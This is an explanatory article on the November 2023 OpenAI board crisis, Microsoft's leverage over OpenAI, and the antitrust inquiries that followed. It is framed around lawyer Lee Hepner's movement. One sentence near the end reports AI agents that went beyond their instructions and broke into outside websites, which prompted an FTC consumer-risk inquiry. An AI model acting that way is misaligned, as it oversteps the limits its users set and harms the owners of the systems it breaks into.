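# Lee Hepner on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and Microsoft's influence

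## Lee Hepner and the five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the charity board that governed OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. In between, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wished to follow him, and nearly all the staff threatened to go. The episode has become a standard case in arguments about how large technology firms gain power over AI laboratories without buying them, and about whether a charity can govern a laboratory that needs billions of dollars from investors.

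Lee Hepner, an American antitrust lawyer, is associated with three claims about the crisis: that Microsoft's investment gave it de facto control of OpenAI, that the partnership needed antitrust scrutiny, and that a nonprofit board could not govern a commercial AI lab. De facto control means the power to decide a company's policy in practice, without owning a majority of it or appointing its board.

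### Hepner and the American Economic Liberties Project

Hepner works in California as Senior Legal Counsel for the American Economic Liberties Project. According to his speaker profile on Legal Talk Network, he began in civil litigation, representing plaintiffs in labor and First Amendment cases, and then spent a decade in and out of government working on policies about corporate power. He has also worked with labor groups and has long experience of state and local policy, according to his contributor page on ProMarket. He and William J. McGee argued in ProMarket that a return to regulation would serve air travelers better than further deregulation. In June 2024 he was a guest on a Legal Talk Network program about the Justice Department's suit against Live Nation and Ticketmaster.

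His employer is a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, seeking stricter enforcement of the merger laws and the break-up of some dominant firms. It belongs to a wider antitrust movement that rejects the view, dominant in American courts since about 1980, that enforcers should look chiefly at consumer prices. People in the movement also consider what a dominant firm can do to workers, suppliers and smaller rivals. In 2023 two lawyers sympathetic to that approach ran federal antitrust enforcement: Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Jonathan Kanter headed the Justice Department's antitrust division.

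There is no known dated statement by Hepner about the crisis, OpenAI's later restructuring, or the lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. Based on the available evidence, the three claims are those of the movement he works in, and the statements that support them come from other people.

### What the board controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had thought a public charity was the most effective vehicle for that mission. The company wrote the letter while seeking to restructure itself, so it had a stake in how it described the founders' motives. OpenAI, Inc. is a charity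 under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, so it has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its purpose, and they chose their own successors.

Training large AI models cost more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a capped-profit company, a commercial subsidiary of the charity that limited investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity. OpenAI expected to offer later investors a lower multiple. The arrangement was meant to let the charity raise commercial money without giving investors unlimited gains, but The Markup (2025) described the cap as a barrier to fundraising.

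The charity's board sat above the subsidiary. According to The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga*, the charity owned a holding company, which held a majority stake in the for-profit company, and Microsoft was a 49 percent investor in the for-profit arm. Microsoft had committed $13 billion, most of it in a January 2023 deal. Yet Bass and Nylen (2023) reported in *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder* that Microsoft told regulators it held no traditional stake and so could not be in control. Microsoft said it had a right to a share of the profits.

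The difference mattered less in November than it might seem, because on either description Microsoft had no seat on the charity's board and no vote on who sat there. In an ordinary company, an investor with 49 percent of the voting shares needs few allies to replace the directors. Neither Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, nor OpenAI's staff could vote the directors out. Anyone who wanted to undo a board decision had to persuade the directors or put pressure on them from outside.

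On paper, the charity was very powerful. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, described the charity's control as "management-level", with profit motives subordinate to the charitable mission. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without first asking the investors, who had put billions into the company.

### From 17 to 29 November 2023

Six people sat on the board on the morning of Friday 17 November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside. Sutskever and the outsiders made a majority of four. That day they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer,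 became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend, Altman and Brockman negotiated with the four remaining directors, and Microsoft took part. Fortune (2023) reported that the talks were fruitless. On Sunday 19 November, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, according to *OpenAI’s meltdown* (Confino, 2023).

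In the early hours of Monday 20 November, before the stock market opened, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. The press treated the hire as complete, including Robison (2023) in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* and The Philadelphia Inquirer in *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023). Altman never took up the post, so "offer" is more accurate than "hire".

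The employees' letter appeared the same day, and more than 700 of about 770 staff soon signed it. They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned, and that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted three days earlier to dismiss Altman, also signed.

The offer and the letter strengthened each other. Microsoft's offer made the threat of mass resignation more credible because it gave the staff somewhere to go together. The offer would have been worth much less if only Altman and Brockman had accepted it. Had the staff moved, the result would have been an acquisition by hiring, in which one company takes over another's people, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the company itself. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. The charity would have kept legal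 control of the laboratory, but few people would have been left in it.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. None of the new board's three members worked for Microsoft. Altman did not regain his board seat at that point.

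The settlement took formal effect on Wednesday 29 November, when Altman resumed his post and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have an observer seat, allowing it to attend board meetings but not vote. Altman's removal on 17 November had surprised Microsoft. An observer would normally hear of such a plan before the public did, but would have no power to block it. Nadella likewise said of OpenAI at Davos in January 2024 that "we definitely don't have control". Fortune (2024) gives him a larger part in the outcome than that remark suggests. According to its account, he and other Microsoft leaders championed the threatened exodus, which helped to steady the company and led most of the old board to resign.

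### How the antitrust movement read the crisis

Nadella's offer immediately alarmed antitrust advocates. The Nation asked whether regulators would challenge a merger in which Microsoft took on the whole staff but neither the company nor its assets changed hands. It then set the question aside because Microsoft probably never meant to hire anyone. Microsoft "did not need to own OpenAI in order to control it", because it already had exclusive contracts and a hold over the computing power OpenAI depended on. The offer was a way to tighten that hold, and the crisis ended with a board friendlier to Microsoft.

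This reading rests on a general theory of corporate power that the magazine called vertical outsourcing. A firm directs independent suppliers or distributors by contract instead of buying them, which is the older practice of vertical integration. Amazon, for instance, sets the routes and pay rates of delivery companies that work only for it, but it employs none of their drivers. Large airlines assign feeder routes to regional carriers that fly under the large airlines' brands. Court decisions of the 1970s made restrictive contracts of this kind easier to defend, and cheap monitoring technology later made them easier to enforce. The dominant firm gets most of the benefits of ownership while avoiding much of the legal responsibility, for example for road accidents or toward workers who want a union. On this theory, Microsoft had good reason not to buy OpenAI, because a formal takeover would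 have made it answerable for what OpenAI did.

The theory explains why a company without a majority stake or board seat may still be in control, but it has weak points as an account of these five days. The directors spent the weekend refusing to reverse themselves, with Microsoft in the talks, and appointed Shear on Sunday. They gave way on Tuesday, after almost the entire staff had threatened to leave. The magazine wrongly placed the reversal by the end of the weekend. Microsoft's pressure in the talks had not been enough, so any claim that it controlled the outcome has to account for the employees' role. The comparison with Amazon's contractors is also loose, because a delivery company has nothing that Amazon cannot get elsewhere, while Microsoft was building its own products on OpenAI's models. The magazine inferred Microsoft's intentions from the company's interests and offered no direct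 evidence of them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the partnership and did not find that Microsoft's material influence, the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises, had increased to de facto control.

Hepner's organisation, the American Economic Liberties Project, approached the matter through merger and investment law. In December 2023, within weeks of Altman's return, it co-signed a letter on minority stakes in AI companies. In January 2024, its research director, Matt Stoller, issued a statement calling such deals "quasi-mergers". That month, the FTC opened an inquiry into investments in AI developers by Microsoft and other large firms.

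Calling a partnership a quasi-merger suggests that an authority should treat it much like a merger. That usually means merger review, in which the authority examines whether a deal may harm competition, either before or after it closes. The Nation instead proposed limits on the contracts themselves, stronger labor law, and wider rules on when one company is liable for the acts of another. It argued that an outright vertical merger would often be preferable to control by contract, because an owner at least answers for what it owns. The demand for antitrust scrutiny therefore covers two programs that do not fit together easily. Merger review might have stopped Microsoft from deepening its ties to OpenAI, but it would have done little about contracts already in force, which were the magazine's main complaint.

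The claim that a nonprofit board could not govern a commercial lab has the least support in this literature. The magazine called the board's mission the central casualty of the affair, but it blamed Microsoft's leverage and did not argue that a charity is the wrong kind of body to run an AI company. If the charitable form was at fault, OpenAI needed a different kind of board. But if the problem was dependence on a single investor, any board might have given way, and the remedy would be to reduce that dependence.

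Some of OpenAI's critics drew the second conclusion, or something close to it, and fought to keep the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to end the nonprofit's control. According to the group, the October 2025 settlement left the nonprofit in control of safety and security decisions and gave it the sole power to appoint the new for-profit company's directors, but the nonprofit now had to share the power to dismiss them.

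## Whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI

OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in November 2023, but that does not mean Microsoft controlled it. Formal control is the voting power to appoint and dismiss directors or to outvote the other owners. De facto control does not require those votes. Bargaining leverage is weaker than either form of control. A partner with leverage can make a decision damaging for the company, but the company can still refuse and accept the consequences, and the partner may hurt itself by using its leverage.

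Microsoft had no formal control of the board, but it could veto some of OpenAI's major decisions, a power that drew little notice at the time. In January 2026 GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, including an OpenAI memo from June 2019 that described approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each needed the consent of partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft could block any of them because it had contributed 85 percent. The veto did not let Microsoft appoint a chief executive, and the directors did not ask for its approval before they dismissed Sam Altman.

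The argument for de facto control therefore rests on Microsoft's practical power:

1. OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft's money and cloud computing.
2. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could carry on without the company.
3. Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff.
4. The board therefore could not hold to a decision that Microsoft opposed.

### Money and computing power

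Microsoft committed its $13 billion in three rounds: $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Much of this was still unpaid when the board acted. The day after the firing, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that the investment came in instalments, with a significant portion as cloud computing instead of cash. He gave no exact figure for what Microsoft had paid.

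OpenAI needed the rest of Microsoft's investment. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) reported that OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. Revenue had since risen to about $80 million a month, but costs had probably risen too. OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centers, and could not easily move them because of a global shortage of specialized chips. Kahn argued that Nadella could threaten to withhold computing and the next payment until Altman returned, and could do serious damage before OpenAI's lawyers got to court. In Kahn's view, Altman had in effect handed Microsoft control by relying on one company for most of OpenAI's money and computing.

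OpenAI did depend on Microsoft, but Kahn was describing what Microsoft could do. Microsoft's executives discussed using the billions it had not yet paid OpenAI to get Altman reinstated. There is no public evidence that they threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing. On 19 November, Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that the company remained committed to the partnership.

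Cutting OpenAI off would also have hurt Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and the programming service GitHub. Nadella testified at the trial of Musk's suit in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. He said that by choosing OpenAI, Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency" on the smaller company, GeekWire reported. In an internal email in April 2022, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's software for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM.

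### The licence and Nadella's remark

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to turn OpenAI's technology into commercial products, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), the three deals also let Microsoft place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in major decisions that affected its commercial use of the technology. Albergotti reported that Microsoft could keep running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers if relations broke down.

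The licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. An early declaration would have cut Microsoft off from later models, which reportedly worried Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). This gave the directors leverage over Microsoft, though they do not appear to have used it in November 2023.

On Monday 20 November, Nadella was asked about the $13 billion in an interview for the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023). He said Microsoft's role was not hands-off: "We are below them, above them, around them." At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about the remark. Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also said he wanted customers to know they "can count on us", The American Bazaar reported.

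The transcript supports him. In his next sentence he listed the low-level code, tools and infrastructure that Microsoft built, and he had just said that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. He was claiming that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI, not that it had authority over OpenAI. The claim still strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, because it is harder for OpenAI to refuse a partner that has an alternative.

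Two other passages in the interview are better evidence about control. Nadella told On With Kara Swisher that Microsoft had no relationship with the nonprofit board, and that the only director he knew was D'Angelo. That counts against de facto control on the day of the firing. He also said Microsoft would never again let itself be surprised in this way and would make sure "the governance gets fixed", so it clearly wanted more influence than it had.

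### Whether Microsoft could take the staff

Brian Callaci, who wrote The Nation's article on vertical outsourcing, doubted that Microsoft ever intended to hire Altman or his colleagues. The court documents show that it had prepared to do so. On the evening of Saturday 18 November, a day before Nadella announced the offer, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had papers ready to register a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. The company put the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the OpenAI equity they had yet to receive. Nadella said in a deposition that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that he would have liked it even less if the staff had gone to competitors. Callaci was probably right that Microsoft preferred another outcome, but he seems to have been wrong to doubt that it would go through with the hiring.

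Microsoft could hire only people who were willing to leave OpenAI, however, and the revolt began before it had offered anyone a job. OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers resigned on the Friday night. GeekWire found that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. The board had also failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

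The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI gave them rights to a share of its profits, much like stock options, and investors were negotiating to buy some of these at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. After the firing, those investors threatened to pull out. Thrive Capital, which was leading the purchase, suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Kahn noted that this gave many employees a reason to leave, or at least to threaten to, unless the board reinstated Altman. Nobody can say how much the staff letter's signatures reflected loyalty rather than the sale, but this part of the pressure came from investors other than Microsoft. Microsoft contributed by promising jobs to people who might otherwise have given up their equity by leaving.

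### Whether the board could hold out

The firing is the main evidence against de facto control. Four directors dismissed Altman, on whom Microsoft's partnership depended, without consulting Microsoft. GeekWire reported that Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Axios, as cited in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), reported that Nadella was warned one minute before the public announcement. On either account, Microsoft had no chance to stop the firing.

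Someone who believes Microsoft had de facto control can answer that a decision has to last, and the board's decision to fire Sam Altman lasted five days. The reason for the reversal therefore matters. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI's staff could have brought about that collapse faster than anyone else.

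If Microsoft had made no job offer, the staff would still have been angry and the share sale still in doubt. Employees might have joined the new company Altman and Brockman were considering, or the competitors who were recruiting them. But the new company would have needed money and scarce chips before it could employ hundreds of people, and competitors would have hired them a few at a time. The directors would have had longer to explain themselves, and Shear could have tried to persuade some employees to stay. The directors would probably still have had to bargain with Altman, perhaps on better terms.

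If the staff had stayed and only Microsoft had objected, the board would still have had a working laboratory, and Nadella had told Murati and Shear that Microsoft would keep working with OpenAI. To force the directors to give in, Microsoft would have had to withhold money or computing power, risking a lawsuit and delays to the models its own products needed. Given OpenAI's losses, that might have worked over several months, but it seems unlikely to have worked by Tuesday.

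The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that Nadella had seemed open to investing billions more in the fall of 2023 but changed his mind after the firing. OpenAI then looked for money and computing power elsewhere. OpenAI survived, but Microsoft had refused only new money, so this does not show that OpenAI could have survived in 2023 if Microsoft had also cut off what it had already promised.

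The staff revolt therefore mattered more than the job offer, though the offer made the revolt faster and more dangerous. The evidence suggests that Microsoft had strong leverage over who would run OpenAI, more than it suggests de facto control. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, argued that Altman's return suited Microsoft better than hiring the staff, because Microsoft could expect more say in OpenAI's decisions with less antitrust risk. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that Microsoft brought about his return.

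### Influence over the new board and the business

Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors is harder to discount. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Scott answered "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Neither joined the board. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI, GeekWire reported. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024.

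GeekWire had earlier described the exchange as closer to "a shadow veto". Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views. Larry Summers's appointment gives some support to each side. Smith called him "too risky", and he was appointed anyway. But Altman had first asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it", which suggests that he thought he needed them to at least accept the choice. The messages are a partial record because they come from exhibits that Musk's lawyers chose to support their case.

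Callaci's argument that Microsoft controlled OpenAI through contracts does not depend on who prevailed in the five-day board crisis. Besides the exclusive licence, he cited in The Nation a ban on OpenAI taking its technology to a rival cloud. The approval rights in the 2019 memo, which he did not mention, would have strengthened his case, as would Murati's deposition. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach a $100 million revenue target in 2022 to keep receiving Microsoft's investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

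This is good evidence that Microsoft shaped OpenAI's commercial priorities. It is weaker evidence of control, because companies often change their plans to win an investor's next payment, and Altman wanted the money. Callaci overestimated how much staying at arm's length protected Microsoft from liability. Musk sued Microsoft for aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. He lost, but Microsoft had to defend itself before a jury.

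### Microsoft's hold under the 2025 and 2026 terms

Microsoft's veto mattered more in 2025 than it had in 2023. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the change. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but also that the conversion required Microsoft's approval.

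The deal closed on 28 October 2025 and gave Microsoft a 27 percent stake. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud work. An independent panel must now verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel finds. The directors thus lost their only contractual means of cutting Microsoft off from the technology. Fortune reported that the deal also allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

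The new terms also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Smith had projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion under the old terms. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft now owns more of the for-profit company than the nonprofit does.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing has fallen much further. Six days after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI enlarged the cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to Index.vn. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* sets out further changes made in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Microsoft's.

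OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, but only until 2030 and up to a fixed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes that limit as unspecified; GeekWire cited a report in The Information that put it at $38 billion. Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI is now larger and more secure than in 2023, but a threat to withhold computing power would be much weaker.

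## Whether antitrust law reached the partnership

The parts of antitrust law that might have applied to Microsoft cover acquisitions, directors who serve two competitors, and contracts that restrain trade. The law does not forbid one company to have leverage over another, so Hepner's organisation and others who called for scrutiny had to fit the partnership into one of those categories, and it did not fit neatly into any of them.

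### Acquisitions under American law

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large deal to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. In 2023 this requirement could apply to deals above $111.4 million, far less than the $10 billion Microsoft committed that January. But OpenAI's commercial arm was a limited liability company, and a buyer of an interest in such a company has to notify only if it gains control. The rules define control as a right to at least half the profits, or at least half the assets on dissolution. The Nation, among others, put Microsoft's interest at 49 percent.

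Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that Microsoft had not notified regulators of the investment because it did not amount to control under American law. That explanation fits the rules, but it depends heavily on OpenAI's unusual legal form. An investor buying voting shares in an ordinary corporation would normally have had to notify regulators long before reaching 49 percent.

A deal that escapes notification can still be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, bans any acquisition of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition. The buyer doesn't have to gain control, and the government can sue years later. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied section 7 to the chemical company du Pont, which had bought a 23 percent stake in General Motors nearly forty years earlier. Du Pont sold paint and fabric to General Motors, and the court found that the stake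 had helped du Pont win that business.

Microsoft also supplied a company in which it had invested, so the precedent has some force. A section 7 case against Microsoft would still have been difficult, because the government would have had to persuade a court that a right to profits counted as stock, or that the exclusive licence counted as an asset. It would then have had to define a market and show probable harm in it.

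### Shared directors and the observer seat

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The Department of Justice and FTC explained in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that whoever brings the case need not prove that the overlap did any harm, because Congress wanted to remove the temptation to collude. The law makes exceptions for companies that barely compete, for instance if either company's competing sales are less than two percent of its total sales.

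The agencies filed the statement in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk alleged two overlaps between the companies' boards: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had sat on both from March 2017 to March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, had held the observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. The defendants replied that the court had nothing to decide because both had left.

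The agencies disagreed. They cited a 1981 appeals court decision that let a case continue even though the director had resigned and sworn to avoid such posts in future. A company must make it "absolutely clear" that it will not break the same law again. Sensitive information that a director has passed on may also distort competition for as long as it stays sensitive. The agencies took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true.

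Each allegation has a weakness. Hoffman was a full director, but section 8 gives a director one year to leave if the two companies become competitors after the appointment. He left in time if they began to compete seriously when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but an earlier date would weaken his position. The companies plainly competed while Templeton held her seat, but she was a nonvoting observer, and section 8 mentions only directors and officers. The agencies cited rulings in which courts refused to let companies avoid the ban by giving their agents on a rival's board another title, but it is unsettled whether that reasoning covers an observer.

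Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while British and American inquiries were still open. It told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that it no longer needed the role. Microsoft had once held a much stronger right, to appoint a director to the nonprofit board. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the 2019 and 2021 agreements included this right. Microsoft never used it, and the companies left it out of the 2023 agreements. If it had, one of its nominees could have been on the board when the directors voted on Altman.

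### What the European authorities found

British merger law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence, de facto control and a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. The power to veto another company's proposals can amount to material influence, but not to de facto control. Moving up a level counts as a new merger. The CMA must also show that the target has enough UK turnover, or that the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service. It normally has four months to act once a completed deal is public.

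The CMA believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. The CMA had not investigated at the time because the AI sector was young and OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreement. The CMA again decided against an inquiry, this time because Microsoft's influence probably dated from 2019 and had not changed. By the end of 2023 the deadline for reviewing the acquisition of material influence had passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

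On 15 November 2023, two days before the board fired Altman, Germany's Federal Cartel Office announced that the partnership was not subject to German merger control. The office concluded that Microsoft had gained a competitively significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany. It said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

The European Commission had less room to act than either, because EU merger law has no category like material influence. It requires a buyer to gain lasting power to exercise decisive influence. The Commission began looking at the partnership in January 2024. In June its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said Microsoft had not gained lasting control. She added that the Commission would ask about the exclusivity terms, which fall under the separate rules on restrictive agreements.

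Only the CMA has published a detailed account of what happened in November 2023. It invited comments on 8 December 2023, citing Microsoft's potentially important part in Altman's return, and then reviewed both companies' internal documents. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors after the firing. The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition themselves. Microsoft's views on the new board reached OpenAI through Altman and were not decisive.

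The commercial evidence was worse for Microsoft. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. OpenAI consulted Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA also found that Microsoft's hold over computing power let it put significant pressure on OpenAI.

OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used this position. The CMA removed the details from the published text for commercial confidentiality. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would require it to bargain with Microsoft, so it had a reason to stress Microsoft's power. Its earlier denial had equally served its interests,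 since it might have ended the inquiry.

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft "exerts a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but does not control it. The CMA had no jurisdiction because there had been no change of control, so it did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition. It said its decision did not settle that question.

The finding concerned the partnership as it stood in 2025. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft, including a January 2025 agreement that let it buy some computing power elsewhere. The inquiry lasted fifteen months. A decision in early 2024, before those changes, might have gone the other way, although the authority's reading of the November events suggests that Microsoft lacked de facto control even then.

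Critics argued that the government's pressure on regulators to promote growth may have influenced the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Their suspicion had some basis, since the government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive that January. But the CMA's published reasoning is detailed and often unflattering to Microsoft, and the critics would need to show where it goes wrong.

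### Whether hiring the staff would have been an acquisition

On 20 November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to nearly everyone at OpenAI without buying any shares or buildings, which raised a harder antitrust question than its investment had. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called this "a de facto acquisition" of a business in which Microsoft had been only a minority investor. Lima and DiMolfetta, in *Microsoft’s Altman ‘acquisition’ stokes fear AI control is consolidating*, also quoted George Rakis of the advocacy group NextGen Competition, who warned that Microsoft could obtain OpenAI's intellectual property without federal approval. A person familiar with the FTC's thinking told them that officials already suspected large technology firms of structuring their AI investments to avoid review.

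Daniel Castro, vice president of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the alarm "predictable but laughable". He argued that no company owns talent and that hundreds of people had just shown they were willing to leave the leading AI laboratory. California law supports his first point because it voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

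Castro's argument is a good answer to the fear that large firms have locked up the best researchers, but a weaker answer to Weber. Although each employee was free to leave, they proposed to move together to a company that already had a licence to the technology they had built. Microsoft would have gained a working laboratory, and merger law exists to examine what happens when one competitor absorbs another's business.

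Microsoft did something similar on a smaller scale in March 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection survived but changed its business.

The CMA decided in September 2024 that this was a merger, because the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business that had passed to Microsoft. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the arrangement a merger in substance, but the deal was too small to fall under EU rules directly. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no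 power to review themselves. Germany's cartel office agreed in November 2024 that acquisition by hiring can fall under merger control, but found that Inflection had too little business in Germany for it to intervene.

By the same reasoning, a transfer of OpenAI's staff would very probably have been a merger in Britain. It would also have been much harder to clear, because the CMA regarded OpenAI as a leading developer of AI models and Microsoft was developing its own. Weber's view therefore looks better now than it did that Monday, at least in Europe. American law is less settled. Section 7 covers stock and assets but not employees, so the government would have had to base its case on the licence and the know-how. The FTC reportedly examined whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid notification.

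### The American inquiries

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. The FTC (2025) published the staff report a year later, on 17 January. The staff wrote that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, consultation rights and some exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. They warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and staff, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. They did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

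In November 2024, press reports described a separate, broader FTC antitrust investigation of Microsoft that covered cloud computing, software licensing and AI. There is no public sign that it has led to a case over OpenAI. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, after several had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and broken into outside websites. That inquiry concerns dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It is not the scrutiny of the partnership that antitrust advocates had sought.

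### The case for the partnership

Microsoft's defence has been consistent. When the CMA opened its inquiry, Brad Smith said that the partnership had increased competition in AI and left both companies independent. He contrasted the partnership with Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind. Training a leading model takes more money and computing power than a young company can usually find, so without a partner OpenAI might never have become a serious rival to Google. The CMA accepted that partnerships can give developers scarce resources and bring their models to market sooner.

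Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's conduct as evidence that OpenAI was independent. In August 2023 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses, aimed at customers Microsoft already served. In 2024 it made a deal with Apple and connected ChatGPT to Google's file storage service as well as Microsoft's. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop.

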